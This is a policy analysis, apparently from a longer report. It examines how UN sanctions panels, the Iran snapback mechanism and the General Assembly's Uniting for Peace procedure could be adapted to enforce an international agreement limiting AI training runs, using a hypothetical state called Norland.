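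The team's work seems to help governments that already want to act. In October 2026, its members and the European Union highlighted its findings and welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions over North Korean hacking and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

A similar group might be better at tracking chips than labourers. The Monitoring Team already includes every main country in the chip supply chain except Taiwan, and its members could follow a shipment from the factory using records they can demand under their own laws. But few governments would trust such a group to investigate an American data centre, and China would have good reason to reject its findings about a Chinese one.

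### Should a panel's mandate expire?

The Syria team and the North Korea panel closed because their mandates had end dates, and Russia could veto each resolution needed to renew them. The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so easing them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. China and Russia circulated proposals to ease them in 2019 and 2021, but the sanctions are still in force, now without the panel that monitored them.

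The Council could use this in a resolution on Norland by creating a panel that lasts as long as the sanctions do. Norland's protector would then need nine votes and no veto from another permanent member to close it. The inspectors in Iraq also had open-ended mandates. But such a body can outlive its purpose. The Council did not close the second Iraqi inspectorate until June 2007, more than four years after the invasion, and Iraq's oil money paid for it in the meantime.

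The more serious objection is that a permanent member might refuse to create a panel it could never close. Time limits became common after the 1990s, partly because France and Russia had watched the United States and Britain use the threat of a veto to keep broad sanctions on Iraq for years. Russia might not have supported the Syria team in 2015 if the team's mandate had been permanent. Without the team, the attacks it investigated would have had no official attribution, so a panel that expires can still be much better than none.

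If Council members will only agree to a panel with an end date, the drafters could make that date less disruptive. A mandate of three or five years would spare the staff an annual fight over their jobs. That fight badly weakened the Syria team in 2016, even though the Council eventually renewed its mandate. The resolution could also require the panel to publish its main report several months before the renewal vote. Under that rule, Russia would have seen the Khan Shaykhun report before voting, as it requested, though it would probably have found another reason to object.

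An open-ended mandate would not be enough if members could still block the appointment of experts. The Council authorised a panel on Iran in 2025 and the Secretary-General proposed its members, but they were never approved, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). An American diplomat complained that members had also delayed or refused appointments to the panels on Yemen and the Central African Republic. To prevent this, the resolution could let the Secretary-General appoint experts without the committee's consent and keep them in post until successors arrive. It could also require the UN to publish their reports within a fixed time. Permanent members would resist losing control over appointments and publication.

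Another option is to put the investigators in the AI agency and let its members vote on their mandate and budget by majority, as the chemical weapons watchdog does. Such a unit would lack the Council's authority when it wrote to a country outside the treaty. But the North Korea panel had that authority and still got no answer to 40% of its letters, so the loss may be smaller than it looks. The unit could also investigate the United States and China, for which the Council would never create a panel, though it would still need their permission to enter a data centre.

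## Can sanctions be made to return without a vote?

Russia ended two investigations by vetoing the renewal of their mandates. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same power to block renewal against the accused state. Iran's relief from sanctions would lapse after a complaint unless the Council voted to continue it, so a veto would bring the sanctions back, a mechanism diplomats call snapback. The Council's sanctions have returned this way once, in September 2025, though Russia and China deny that they returned. No AI agreement has a snapback clause, so any lesson for AI comes from that one disputed case.

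### How snapback works

Under the deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council agreed in resolution 2231 of July 2015 to lift the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. The deal's participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Iran. Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution set out how the sanctions could return, a procedure that UN News (2025) summarises:

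1. A participating state notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal. It doesn't need anyone else's agreement.
2. A thirty-day clock starts. Any Council member may propose a resolution to continue the relief, and if nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on that resolution, which needs nine votes and no veto.
4. If the resolution passes, the relief continues. If it fails, the old sanctions apply again when the thirty days are over.

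Ordinarily, a British proposal for sanctions on Iran would need nine votes and no veto from Russia or China. Under snapback, Russia would need nine votes to continue sanctions relief, and Britain, France or the United States could veto it. A British veto would restore the sanctions even if the other fourteen members wanted the relief to continue.

Snapback did not require a change to the UN Charter, and no permanent member gave up its veto. All five voted in July 2015 for the resolution that contained it. Once it was in force, Russia and China could undo it only with a new resolution, which the Western members could veto. They probably agreed because the 2015 resolution lifted sanctions on a partner and because snapback would expire after ten years, on 18 October 2025.

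The deal also had its own complaints procedure. A dispute would go to a commission of the participants, then to their foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board, and then back to the commission. This would take about thirty-five days unless the participants agreed to extend it. One of the main disputes later was whether a state had to complete this procedure before going to the Council.

### The American attempt of 2020

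The United States left the deal in May 2018 but tried to use snapback two years later. A UN arms embargo on Iran was due to end in October 2020, and only the Dominican Republic had joined the United States in voting to extend it. On 20 August, Mike Pompeo, the Secretary of State, notified the Council that Iran was breaking the deal. He argued that the United States could still use snapback because resolution 2231 named it as a participant and nobody had amended the resolution.

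Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members, including Britain, France and Germany, objected that a country that had announced its withdrawal from the deal could not use the deal's remedies. The Council's presidents in August and September, Indonesia and Niger, declined to put a draft to the vote. On 19 September the United States declared that the sanctions were back, but hardly any other government agreed, and Guterres said he could not act while the question was unsettled. The Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

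Read literally, the resolution brings the sanctions back unless the Council adopts another resolution to stop them, so the missing vote should not have mattered. In practice, someone at the UN has to reissue the blacklist, and customs officers around the world have to apply it. Neither happened in 2020, because nearly everyone thought the United States had no right to trigger the sanctions' return.

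### The return of sanctions in 2025

Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany waited until 28 August 2025 to notify the Council. The thirty-day process had to finish before the expiry date of 18 October, so a notification after mid-September would have come too late. Russia was also due to take over the Council's presidency in October.

The three governments offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran accounted for its highly enriched uranium, complied with its inspection obligations and resumed direct talks with the United States. Iran rejected all three conditions, according to the American delegate in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), an automatic transcript of a Council meeting the following March.

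On 19 September South Korea, then the Council's president, put forward a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Four members voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained, CGTN (2025) reported. South Korea abstained on its own draft, which it had submitted only because the procedure required it. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal until 18 April 2026 to allow more time for talks. That draft failed by the same vote, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025).

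Six resolutions passed between 2006 and 2010 took effect again on the evening of 27 September, New York time. The deal had let Iran enrich some uranium, but Iran now had to suspend all enrichment. The asset freezes and bans on arms and missile technology also returned. Iran Watch (2025) reported that the UN reissued its blacklist the next day and that the European Union quickly passed regulations to apply the sanctions.

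The 2025 proposal to continue sanctions relief fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so the Western members' vetoes made no difference. This was an easy test because most of the Council did not support the proposal. Nobody knows whether other governments would have applied the sanctions if fourteen members had voted for relief and one permanent member had overruled them. The reaction to the American claim in 2020 suggests that many would not have.

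Snapback took thirty days, whereas the Council had needed fifteen months to impose its first sanctions on Iran. But the thirty days began only when the Europeans chose to send their letter, about six years after Iran had started to exceed the limits.

### Was the notification valid?

Russia gave its fullest legal argument at the Council meeting in March 2026. It said the three European governments had broken the deal by failing to deliver the trade benefits Iran was promised and by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in October 2023. Under the clean hands doctrine, a party that breaks an agreement cannot use that agreement's remedies. Russia said opinions of the International Court of Justice supported this, probably meaning the Namibia opinion of 1971, in which the Court made a similar point.

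Russia also argued that the Europeans had never properly started the deal's complaints procedure, let alone completed it. It concluded that the letter of 28 August was void, that the vote of 19 September had no effect, and that resolution 2231 and all its provisions expired on 18 October. Russia accused UN officials of acting illegally when they restored the sanctions committee's website and blacklist. China added that the Council had never agreed that the Europeans were entitled to use snapback.

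Britain and France replied that they had followed paragraphs 11 and 12 exactly, and that both the UN Secretariat and the IAEA treated the old resolutions as restored. The Europeans say they started the complaints procedure in January 2020. At a June 2026 meeting, according to UN Transcripts, the French delegate also cited Iran's breaches since 2019, the offers it had turned down in 2021 and 2022, and seven discussions with Iran before the notification.

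The Europeans have the stronger case. Paragraph 11 requires only that a state believe there has been significant non-performance, and does not require it to use the complaints procedure first. China's objection is the weakest, since the purpose of snapback was to make the Council's agreement unnecessary. The clean hands argument has some force, because the Europeans kept sanctions past the agreed date, although they blamed Iran's earlier breaches. But if any failure to perform removed the right to complain, a state accused of cheating could nearly always block the complaint by finding a fault in its accuser.

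Russia's argument is strongest on the complaints procedure, because the deal describes that procedure as the route to the Council and more than five years passed between the European complaint and the notification. No court has ruled on the dispute, and a ruling might not change what Russia and China do.

### A sanctions committee that two members say does not exist

The restored resolutions provided for a sanctions committee, known as the 1737 Committee after the resolution that created it, and a panel of experts. Both depended on decisions that still required consensus, so Russia and China could block most of their work without casting a veto.

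Russia called the Council's first meeting on the subject after snapback, in December 2025, a meeting on a "non-existent agenda item", according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place*. In March 2026 the United States, as the Council's president, scheduled a briefing on the committee's work. Russia and China responded by blocking the Council's programme for the month, and also objected to the committee's draft report. Colombia tried again in June with the same result, as Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes.

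By then the committee had held no meetings. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, had proposed eight people for the panel, and the United States had proposed changes to the blacklist. The committee approved neither, apparently because Russia and China were opposed. It did let through thirteen requests to exempt money from the asset freeze. In response to those requests, Russia and China wrote only that they did not recognise the committee, and nobody counted their letters as objections.

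The United States argued that by formally objecting to a report, Russia and China had admitted that the committee exists. This is unconvincing, because a government can oppose a body's work while denying that the body is lawful. Oddly, Russia and China's position left the committee able to grant exceptions to the sanctions but unable to update the list of people subject to them.

The Council's other committees still had no chairs in August. The ten elected members and the five about to join called this the longest such delay in the Council's history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). Russia blamed the Europeans, who refused to settle the other chairs unless the Iran committee was included.

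Three votes show how much depended on whether a decision was procedural:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Hold a meeting on the committee | 11 | China, Russia | Pakistan, Somalia | Adopted |
| 9 June | Hold a meeting on the committee | 11 | China, Russia | Pakistan, Somalia | Adopted |
| 17 September | Renew the panel of experts for a year | 11 | China, Russia | Pakistan, Somalia | Vetoed |

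The panel vetoed in September had never had any members (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, Reuters). Unlike the panel, the committee has no fixed term (*UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, The Citizen), so it still exists on paper.

Western governments have since looked for other ways to monitor the sanctions. After the veto, the American delegation said it would focus on getting a chair for the committee and updating the blacklist, Anadolu reported. By 1 October the United States was also pressing for a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). One possible model is the team of governments that replaced the North Korea panel, Associated Press reported. No Iran body appears to have begun work by early December.

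Liberia had suggested a less divisive stopgap in June, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The Council would ask the Secretary-General for temporary reports prepared by UN staff. The idea was practical because UN staff had reported on resolution 2231 twice a year while the deal was in force. But the Council would have to vote on the request, and Russia and China could probably veto it.

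### What snapback achieved

Snapback restored the legal duty to apply UN sanctions on Iran. *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026) records that Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, told the General Assembly on 1 October 2026 that the sanctions were "binding on every Member State". Many governments behave as if she is right. The European Union changed its law, and France said that states from several regions had asked the committee for exemptions, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the sanctions had lapsed.

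Russia and China say the sanctions do not bind them, and the United States accuses Russia of ignoring them. According to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, the United States says Russia has repeatedly acquired short-range missiles from Iran and supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. Without a panel, no independent UN investigator can check such claims. This matters a lot for an arms embargo, because Russia and China are two of the few countries likely to sell Iran advanced weapons.

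Snapback has not restored inspections or made Iran give up its enriched uranium. It is hard to say how much pressure the UN sanctions have added, because the United States already had much broader sanctions of its own and then went to war with Iran. The UN sanctions never banned Iran's oil exports, its main source of foreign income.

### A snapback clause for AI

Snapback restores sanctions that the Council has already imposed. The Council had sanctioned Iran before the nuclear deal, but it has never imposed sanctions over AI, so an AI version would have nothing to restore. One solution is to wait for a first offence. If the Council sanctioned Norland and Norland then agreed to stop its training runs, the Council could suspend the sanctions on condition that they would return if Norland cheated again. This would follow the Iranian precedent closely, but the sanctions for the first breach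 would not be automatic.

The alternative is to adopt the sanctions in advance. When the AI agreement took effect, the Council would pass a Chapter VII resolution determining that certain serious breaches threaten the peace. The resolution would list the sanctions for these breaches and suspend those sanctions for every state until a valid notification named an offender. The Council imposed general rules on all states in 2001 and 2004, but it has never approved sanctions against offenders it could not yet name. Governments that objected to the earlier resolutions would object more strongly to this one.

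The sanctions could come in two stages. The first would order the accused state to pause the run, preserve its records and admit inspectors. The second would ban other states from selling it advanced chips or renting it computing power. The table compares the rest of the design with the Iranian version.

| | Iran | An AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it | Any one participating state | Three members from at least two of the UN's five regional groups, after a report from the AI agency |
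| Grounds for contesting the trigger | Left unclear | A state that leaves the agreement loses the right to notify; other alleged breaches do not affect it |
| Time before sanctions | Thirty days, arguably after a complaints procedure of about thirty-five | Ten days, with no earlier procedure |
| Monitors | A panel that needed consensus on its members and regular renewal | Agency staff already in post, with no end date |
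| Committee | Consensus on its chair, reports and blacklist | The Council's president chairs it by default; reports and listings stand unless nine members object |
| Expiry | After ten years | After ten years, but a notification sent before then remains valid |

Requiring several states and an agency report would make a malicious or mistaken trigger less likely, but it would also make the clause harder to use. If the states had to come from more than one regional group, Britain, France and Germany would have needed a fourth participant in 2025, and the only ones outside their group were Russia, China and Iran. An AI agreement with a hundred members would offer many more possible partners. But if the agency had to report first, a state could prevent a trigger by delaying the agency, so a report that inspectors had been refused access should be enough.

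The clock is set at ten days because training is fast. In the earlier example, the agency's letter about Norland's smelter reached the Council on about day 35 of a 72-day run. If three states sent their notification the same day, a ten-day clock would end on day 45, with 27 days of training left. A thirty-day clock would end on day 65. If the states had to complete a thirty-five-day complaints procedure before the thirty-day clock started, the sanctions would return on day 100, four weeks after the run had finished.

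Even on day 45, a chip ban would not affect the 4,000 chips already in the smelter, so it would mostly prevent the next run. The order to pause would matter more, but Norland might ignore it, as Iran ignored the order to suspend enrichment in 2006. The threat of sanctions might be more useful than the sanctions themselves, because Norland would have ten days to avoid them by opening the building. The clause should therefore cancel the notification if the agency confirms full access.

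Resolution 2231 gave some protection to contracts signed with Iran before the sanctions returned. If an AI resolution did the same, Norland could spend the ten days signing long leases for computing power abroad. The resolution should instead require suppliers to stop providing computing power when the ten days end, even under contracts already signed.

The clearest lesson from 2026 is that an AI version should settle the monitors' appointments, their reporting rules and the committee's chair before anyone is accused. The legal duties returned automatically, but nearly everything that required a new decision stalled. An AI version should also protect the monitors' funding. The United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%, so a monitoring team funded in the same proportions would rely on the two leading AI states for more than two-fifths of its income. Members could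 pay two years' costs into a reserve at the start so that the team could outlast a short dispute over dues.

### Would the United States or China accept it?

Suppose the AI agency reports that the United States has refused inspectors entry to a cluster in Texas, and three members send a notification. The United States proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions against it suspended, but China vetoes it. On day ten the sanctions return, and every UN member has a legal duty to stop supplying the United States with advanced chips. The United States cannot veto the sanctions' return, because no resolution is needed for it. If the cluster were in Inner Mongolia, an American veto would bring back sanctions against China in the same way.

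Neither country seems likely to accept this. Each would let its main rival turn an accusation into binding sanctions, with only the agency's report and two or three other governments as a safeguard. The veto, which now protects permanent members, could then be used against them. An American administration that rejects global governance of AI would have no reason to ask the Senate to approve such an arrangement. China would have to accept a procedure it says Western governments abused in 2025.

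The best argument for the United States and China to accept sanctions that return without a vote is that the threat would be mutual. Each might tolerate the large political risk of being sanctioned in return for a credible way to punish the other. But sanctions on either country would be very hard to enforce and might not work. Russia and China have refused to apply restored sanctions to Iran, a partner, so the United States or China could hardly be expected to comply with sanctions on itself.

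The resolution could exempt the five permanent members from the sanctions but keep the automatic steps that carry no penalty, such as publishing the agency's report. That would be much easier to adopt, but it would write the unequal treatment of states like Norland into the text.

An exempting clause would be most useful against the permanent members' partners. A permanent member would have to accept the clause before anyone knew which state would be accused, and could not later use its veto to protect a partner. Russia and China accepted such a commitment over Iran in 2015, but they got immediate sanctions relief for Iran in return, and they may be warier now. The United States might also hesitate to expose the Gulf states where its companies are building data centres to sanctions it could not veto.

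If the permanent members did agree, a patron could still refuse to apply the sanctions. The effect would depend on what the patron supplied. Russia's refusal badly weakens the arms embargo on Iran because Russia makes the weapons Iran wants. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from the United States and its partners, so a chip ban on Norland could work fairly well without Chinese or Russian help as long as Chinese chips remain scarce and less capable. A chip ban on an American partner would have little effect without American help.

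## What can the General Assembly do when the Council is blocked?

Suppose no snapback clause covers Norland, and China vetoes a Council resolution banning chip sales to it. Norland's critics can take the case to the General Assembly within days. No country has a veto there, but the Assembly can only recommend measures. It has never handled a case like this over AI, so the evidence of what it can do comes from wars, colonial disputes and apartheid.

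### How Uniting for Peace works

When the Soviet Union ended its boycott of the Council in August 1950, during the Korean War, the United States looked for a way around the Soviet veto. The General Assembly provided one on 3 November, when it passed resolution 377, *Uniting for peace* (1950), by 52 votes to 5.

Under its 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, the UN General Assembly can recommend collective measures if disagreement among the permanent members has kept the Council from doing its job and there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can recommend armed force only in the case of a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. An unlicensed training run would probably count as a threat at most, so the Assembly could recommend a chip embargo on Norland but not an air strike.

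If the Assembly is not already sitting, it can meet in an emergency special session within twenty-four hours of a request. Nine Council members or a majority of the UN's members (currently 97 of 193) can make the request. *Uniting for Peace* (2024), a survey by United Nations University, counts eight requests from the Council and four from the wider membership.

The Council's request for an emergency session of the General Assembly is a procedural decision, so no permanent member can veto it. On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. Two days later it voted against calling an emergency session, but the request passed by eleven votes to one, with three abstentions, according to UN News' *Security Council vote sets up emergency UN General Assembly session on Ukraine* (2022).

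Lawyers disagree about whether a permanent member must actually cast a veto before the Assembly can act. The usual view is that a threat is enough, but Larry Johnson, a former legal adviser to the IAEA, argues in *Uniting for Peace* (2014) that only a real veto counts. This could matter in a case against the United States or China, because other Council members would probably drop the case before a vote. If they meant to take it to the Assembly, they would have a reason to hold the vote and make the accused government veto the draft in public.

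The General Assembly needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a recommendation on peace and security. Abstentions and absences don't count, so a text passes if it gets at least twice as many votes in favour as against.

The Assembly can also recommend measures without invoking Uniting for Peace, and it has passed many resolutions on Syria's war this way. In 1950 it met for only about three months a year, so an emergency session was often the only quick option. It now meets throughout the year when it needs to, so an emergency session mostly adds speed and attention.

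### What the Charter allows

The General Assembly's powers come from the Charter, and the Uniting for Peace resolution did not add to them. The Charter lets the Assembly discuss anything within the UN's remit and, under Article 14, recommend measures for the "peaceful adjustment of any situation".

Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it. Members once took this literally, and in January 1951 the Council removed Korea from its agenda so that the Assembly could act. But the two bodies increasingly worked on the same crises at the same time, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice called this "accepted practice" in an opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank. Norland's protector therefore couldn't block an Assembly recommendation by keeping the case on the Council's agenda.

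Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer to the Council any question on which "action" is necessary. The Court explained that word in its 1962 advisory opinion, Certain Expenses. The Assembly had created a peacekeeping force in Egypt and was paying for another operation in the Congo. France and the Soviet Union refused to contribute, partly because they thought the Assembly had exceeded its powers.

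The Court advised, by nine votes to five, that these were legitimate UN expenses. It reasoned that the Charter gives the Council primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace, and reserves only coercive action for it. The Assembly may set up peacekeeping operations and other bodies if the countries they enter agree. United Nations University's *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024) quotes the Court's remark that the Assembly's powers are "not merely hortatory".

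For Norland, this means the Assembly could recommend an embargo, appoint investigators and pay them. It could not order Norland to open the smelter or order a chipmaker's government to stop a shipment. Under Article 103, a binding Council order overrides other treaties, but an Assembly recommendation does not, so a chip exporter would still have to honour any trade agreement it had.

### What a recommendation can change

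An Assembly vote can make that exporter's position easier to defend. World Trade Organization rules allow a country to restrict trade to protect its essential security during an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel accepted this defence from Russia in a dispute with Ukraine, partly because an Assembly resolution had recognised the armed conflict between them. A government that cut off Norland's chips could cite an Assembly vote in the same way, though a panel would still decide for itself whether a training run amounted to an emergency.

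An Assembly vote can also give governments political cover, though this effect is harder to measure. Singapore seldom imposes sanctions without a Council order, but on 5 March 2022, three days after the Assembly condemned the invasion of Ukraine, it restricted exports of electronics and other goods to Russia. Singapore had announced the plan before the vote, so the vote did not cause the decision, but it probably made the decision easier to explain at home and to neighbours.

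The Assembly can also persuade the Council to act, though this may take years. In 1962 it asked states to cut trade and diplomatic relations with South Africa over apartheid, and asked the Council to consider sanctions. According to United Nations University's *Sanctions and Sanctioning Measures* (2024), the Council called for a halt to arms sales the next year, citing the Assembly's vote as a sign of world opinion, and made the arms embargo compulsory in 1977, fifteen years after the Assembly's first request.

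Since about 1980 the Assembly has more often criticised economic sanctions than recommended them, largely because developing countries see them as a tool of rich ones. It made an exception in June 2021, after a military coup in Myanmar, when it voted 119 to 1, with 36 abstentions, to ask states to prevent arms from reaching the country. Two years later Tom Andrews, the UN's independent investigator on Myanmar, estimated that the army had still imported about $1 billion in arms and related goods, mostly from Russia, China and companies in Singapore. Russia and China had abstained from the vote and kept selling. Singapore had voted in favour, and after Andrews's report it investigated the companies, whose shipments then fell sharply.

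### Korea, Suez, Hungary and Ukraine

Four cases bear most directly on a dispute over AI, because each involved a great power or an attempt to cut off strategic goods.

| Case | Council's request | Main Assembly vote (for, against, abstaining) | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China in the Korean War, 1951 | None; the Assembly was in regular session | 47–0–8 for an embargo | The war lasted two more years |
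| Suez, 1956 | 7–2, with 2 abstaining | 64–5–6 for a ceasefire | A ceasefire within five days; British and French troops left by late December |
| Hungary, 1956 | 10–1 | 50–8–15 for Soviet withdrawal | Soviet troops crushed the uprising and stayed until 1991 |
| Ukraine, 2022 | 11–1, with 3 abstaining | 141–5–35 for Russian withdrawal | Russia fought on |

The Korean case is the closest precedent for a chip embargo. The People's Republic of China had sent troops to fight the UN force and did not yet hold China's Council seat or its veto. In May 1951 the Assembly recommended that "every State" stop shipping arms, petroleum, atomic energy materials and goods useful for making weapons to China and North Korea. United Nations University's *Korea (1951)* (2024) describes how a committee collected governments' reports on the steps they had taken and advised on whether to tighten or relax the embargo.

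The United States had already stopped nearly all its trade with China, so the resolution mainly brought other countries closer to the American position. It had little influence over the Soviet Union, China's main supplier. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, was not yet a UN member, and in 1952 it agreed to sell China large amounts of rubber in exchange for rice. An embargo on Norland could fail in the same ways if a large supplier rejected it or a smaller one needed the trade.

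During the Suez crisis of 1956, the Assembly acted against the wishes of two permanent members, Britain and France. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan with the two countries, which wanted to retake the canal that Egypt had nationalised. They vetoed a ceasefire resolution in the Council, then lost the vote on calling an emergency session of the Assembly. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire on 2 November and created its first peacekeeping force five days later. British and French troops had left by 22 December, and Israeli troops withdrew the following March.

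Soviet tanks attacked Budapest on 4 November, while the Suez session was still under way, to put down an anti-Soviet uprising. Within a day, the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution, the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly, and the Assembly demanded a withdrawal. The Soviet Union ignored the demand. Hungary's new government refused to admit UN investigators, who had to work from documents and refugees' testimony.

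Britain's economic dependence on the United States explains most of the difference. Britain was losing its currency reserves and its oil supplies, and the United States refused to help with either until Britain agreed to leave Egypt. The United States had no such economic leverage over the Soviet Union, which traded little with the West, and President Eisenhower would not risk a nuclear war over Hungary. Egypt also consented to the peacekeeping force, while the government that Soviet troops installed in Budapest refused all UN involvement.

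American pressure might have ended the Suez invasion without the Assembly, but the Assembly made withdrawal less humiliating for Britain and France by letting them present it as a handover to UN troops. The Assembly's demands worked when a country able to hurt the offender had already decided to do so. Norland, which buys its chips abroad, would be vulnerable to such pressure, much as Britain was. The United States and China would be much harder to pressure, more like the Soviet Union.

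In 2022, 141 governments voted in the Assembly to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a larger majority than over Suez, but Russia did not withdraw. Only about forty governments imposed sanctions on Russia. The Assembly had not recommended sanctions, so the other hundred or so were not defying it, but governments evidently find it much easier to vote than to give up trade. In November 2022 the Assembly also recommended a register of the war's damage, which the Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation, then created. The register could one day be the basis for compensation.

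### Did anyone use the procedure in 2025 or 2026?

Members reopened two old emergency sessions in those two years but did not call a new one. An adjourned session can resume at members' request, even if there has been no new veto. The session on Palestine, first called in 1997, met in June 2025, eight days after the United States vetoed a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza. The Assembly demanded the ceasefire by 149 votes to 12, with 19 abstentions. The war continued until October, when the United States helped broker a truce.

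The session on Ukraine met in February and December 2025 and again in February 2026:

| Ukraine resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022, demanding Russian withdrawal | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| February 2025, on a just and lasting peace | 93 | 18 | 65 |
| December 2025, on returning Ukrainian children | 91 | 12 | 57 |
| February 2026, on a ceasefire | 107 | 12 | 51 |

The 2025 figures come from *Advancing a comprehensive, just and lasting peace in Ukraine* (2025) and *Return of Ukrainian children*, both by UN Watch, an advocacy group in Geneva. The resolutions' texts differed, so the votes are not strictly comparable, but the drop in support after 2022 is large. In February 2025 the United States voted against a resolution that Ukraine had sponsored. A year later it abstained, as did China, according to the UN's *General Assembly Marks ‘Grim’ Fourth Anniversary of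 War in Ukraine* (2026). An AI case that lasted for years could also lose support, particularly if a leading AI state changed its position.

The Assembly passed up other chances to act. After China and Russia vetoed the resolution on the Strait of Hormuz in April 2026, it held the debate that now follows every veto but recommended nothing. In *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*, Gaston (2026) suggests that this may have been a missed opportunity, since the Assembly has often passed resolutions containing the measures that speakers proposed. She also notes that the Assembly did not take up the American military intervention in Venezuela, during which US forces seized the country's president. It could easily decline to take up a case against the United States over a data centre as well.

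### Legal opinions, investigators and suspensions

The Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which is not binding but carries legal weight. In December 2024 it asked about Israel's duties towards UN agencies. The Court answered in October 2025, and the Assembly endorsed the opinion that December. Ten months is fast for the Court, but it is about four times as long as Norland's training run. An opinion would therefore be more useful on a general question, such as whether a government must stop companies on its territory from building systems that endanger other countries. The Assembly also requested an opinion on climate change, and in July 2025 the Court found that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the environment. Lawyers could try to extend that reasoning to AI.

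The Assembly can also create investigative bodies, as it did for Hungary in 1957 and Syria in 2016. A similar body for AI could trace chip shipments and publish what it found, but it would need consent to enter a data centre. No permanent member could veto its staffing or renewal. A technical team would suit this work better than the Assembly's AI panel, which has no mandate to investigate a state.

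Suspending a country from the UN is harder, because the Charter requires a recommendation from the Council, which any permanent member can veto. The Assembly has sometimes got around this. On 30 October 1974 Britain, France and the United States vetoed South Africa's expulsion. Two weeks later the Assembly's president ruled that the South African delegation could no longer take part, because members had rejected its credentials, the documents that show who represents a country. Members upheld the ruling by 91 to 22, with 19 abstentions, and South Africa did not return to the Assembly until 1994. The legal basis was doubtful, since the UN's lawyers had warned in 1970 that using credentials in this way would amount to suspending a member without the Council.

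Subsidiary bodies have their own rules, and in April 2022 the Assembly suspended Russia from one of them, the 47-member Human Rights Council, by 93 votes to 24 with 58 abstentions. The Assembly could presumably also exclude a state that violates an AI agreement from its Global Dialogue on AI, but Norland might not care about being excluded, and removing the United States or China would make the dialogue much less useful.

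### A chip embargo on Norland

In the smelter case, the agency's letter reaches the Council on about day 35 of a 72-day training run. Suppose the Council votes a week later on a ban on chip sales and rented computing power. Eleven members vote in favour, China and Russia vote against, and two abstain. Nine of the eleven can then call an emergency session of the Assembly. In 2022 the Assembly voted on Ukraine five days after Russia's veto. At that pace, its recommendation on Norland would come on about day 47, with about 25 days of training left.

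If all 193 members voted for or against, the recommendation would need 129 votes. Many would probably stay away or abstain, which would lower the number needed. In February 2026 only 119 members voted for or against a resolution on Ukraine, so 80 votes would have been enough. To block an embargo with 100 supporters, Norland would need 51 governments to vote against it.

Getting the votes looks feasible. In September 2024 the Assembly voted 124 to 14, with 43 abstentions, to ask states to stop supplying Israel with arms that might be used in the occupied Palestinian territory. AI also matters to far more governments than it used to. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised it in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier.

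The Assembly can also outvote a leading AI state. UN News' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) reported that the Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics in October 2026 by 153 votes to 3, over American opposition. But that declaration contained no penalties, and many developing countries might not want to endorse a chip embargo that could later be used against them.

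A large majority would matter less than a few suppliers:

| Supplier | What it provides | If it ignored the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Designs for most advanced AI chips, and much of the world's cloud computing | The embargo would probably fail |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of most of those chips | New chips could still reach Norland, unless American export rules stopped them |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need | Little immediate effect, because the memory is already inside finished chips |
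| Netherlands and Japan | Machines and materials for chip factories | Norland might build its own factory, but that would take many years |
| China | Its own AI chips, mainly from Huawei | Norland would have a second source, though a less capable and scarcer one |
| Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | Resale, shipping and data centres | Norland could buy through middlemen or train abroad over the internet |

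Taiwan has no vote in the Assembly, but a recommendation could be addressed to "every State", as the one in 1951 was. The United States claims the right under its own law to control exports of foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, including nearly all advanced chips, so its decision on whether to follow the recommendation would largely determine Taiwan's.

If the United States supported the embargo, it might restrict new chips almost as well as a binding order would, even without China. The United States could impose much of the embargo without the Assembly, so the vote would mainly help with Malaysia, Singapore and the Emirates, which might be more willing to follow a request from most of the world than one from Washington. Like the snapback sanctions, the embargo would mostly affect Norland's next training run.

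If the United States had cast the veto to protect a partner, such as one of the Gulf states, the same recommendation would have little effect. American companies would keep selling. Taiwan and South Korea could refuse to supply the chips and memory, since American law can't force a foreign company to sell. But both depend on the United States for their defence, and neither seems likely to risk losing that protection over an Assembly vote.

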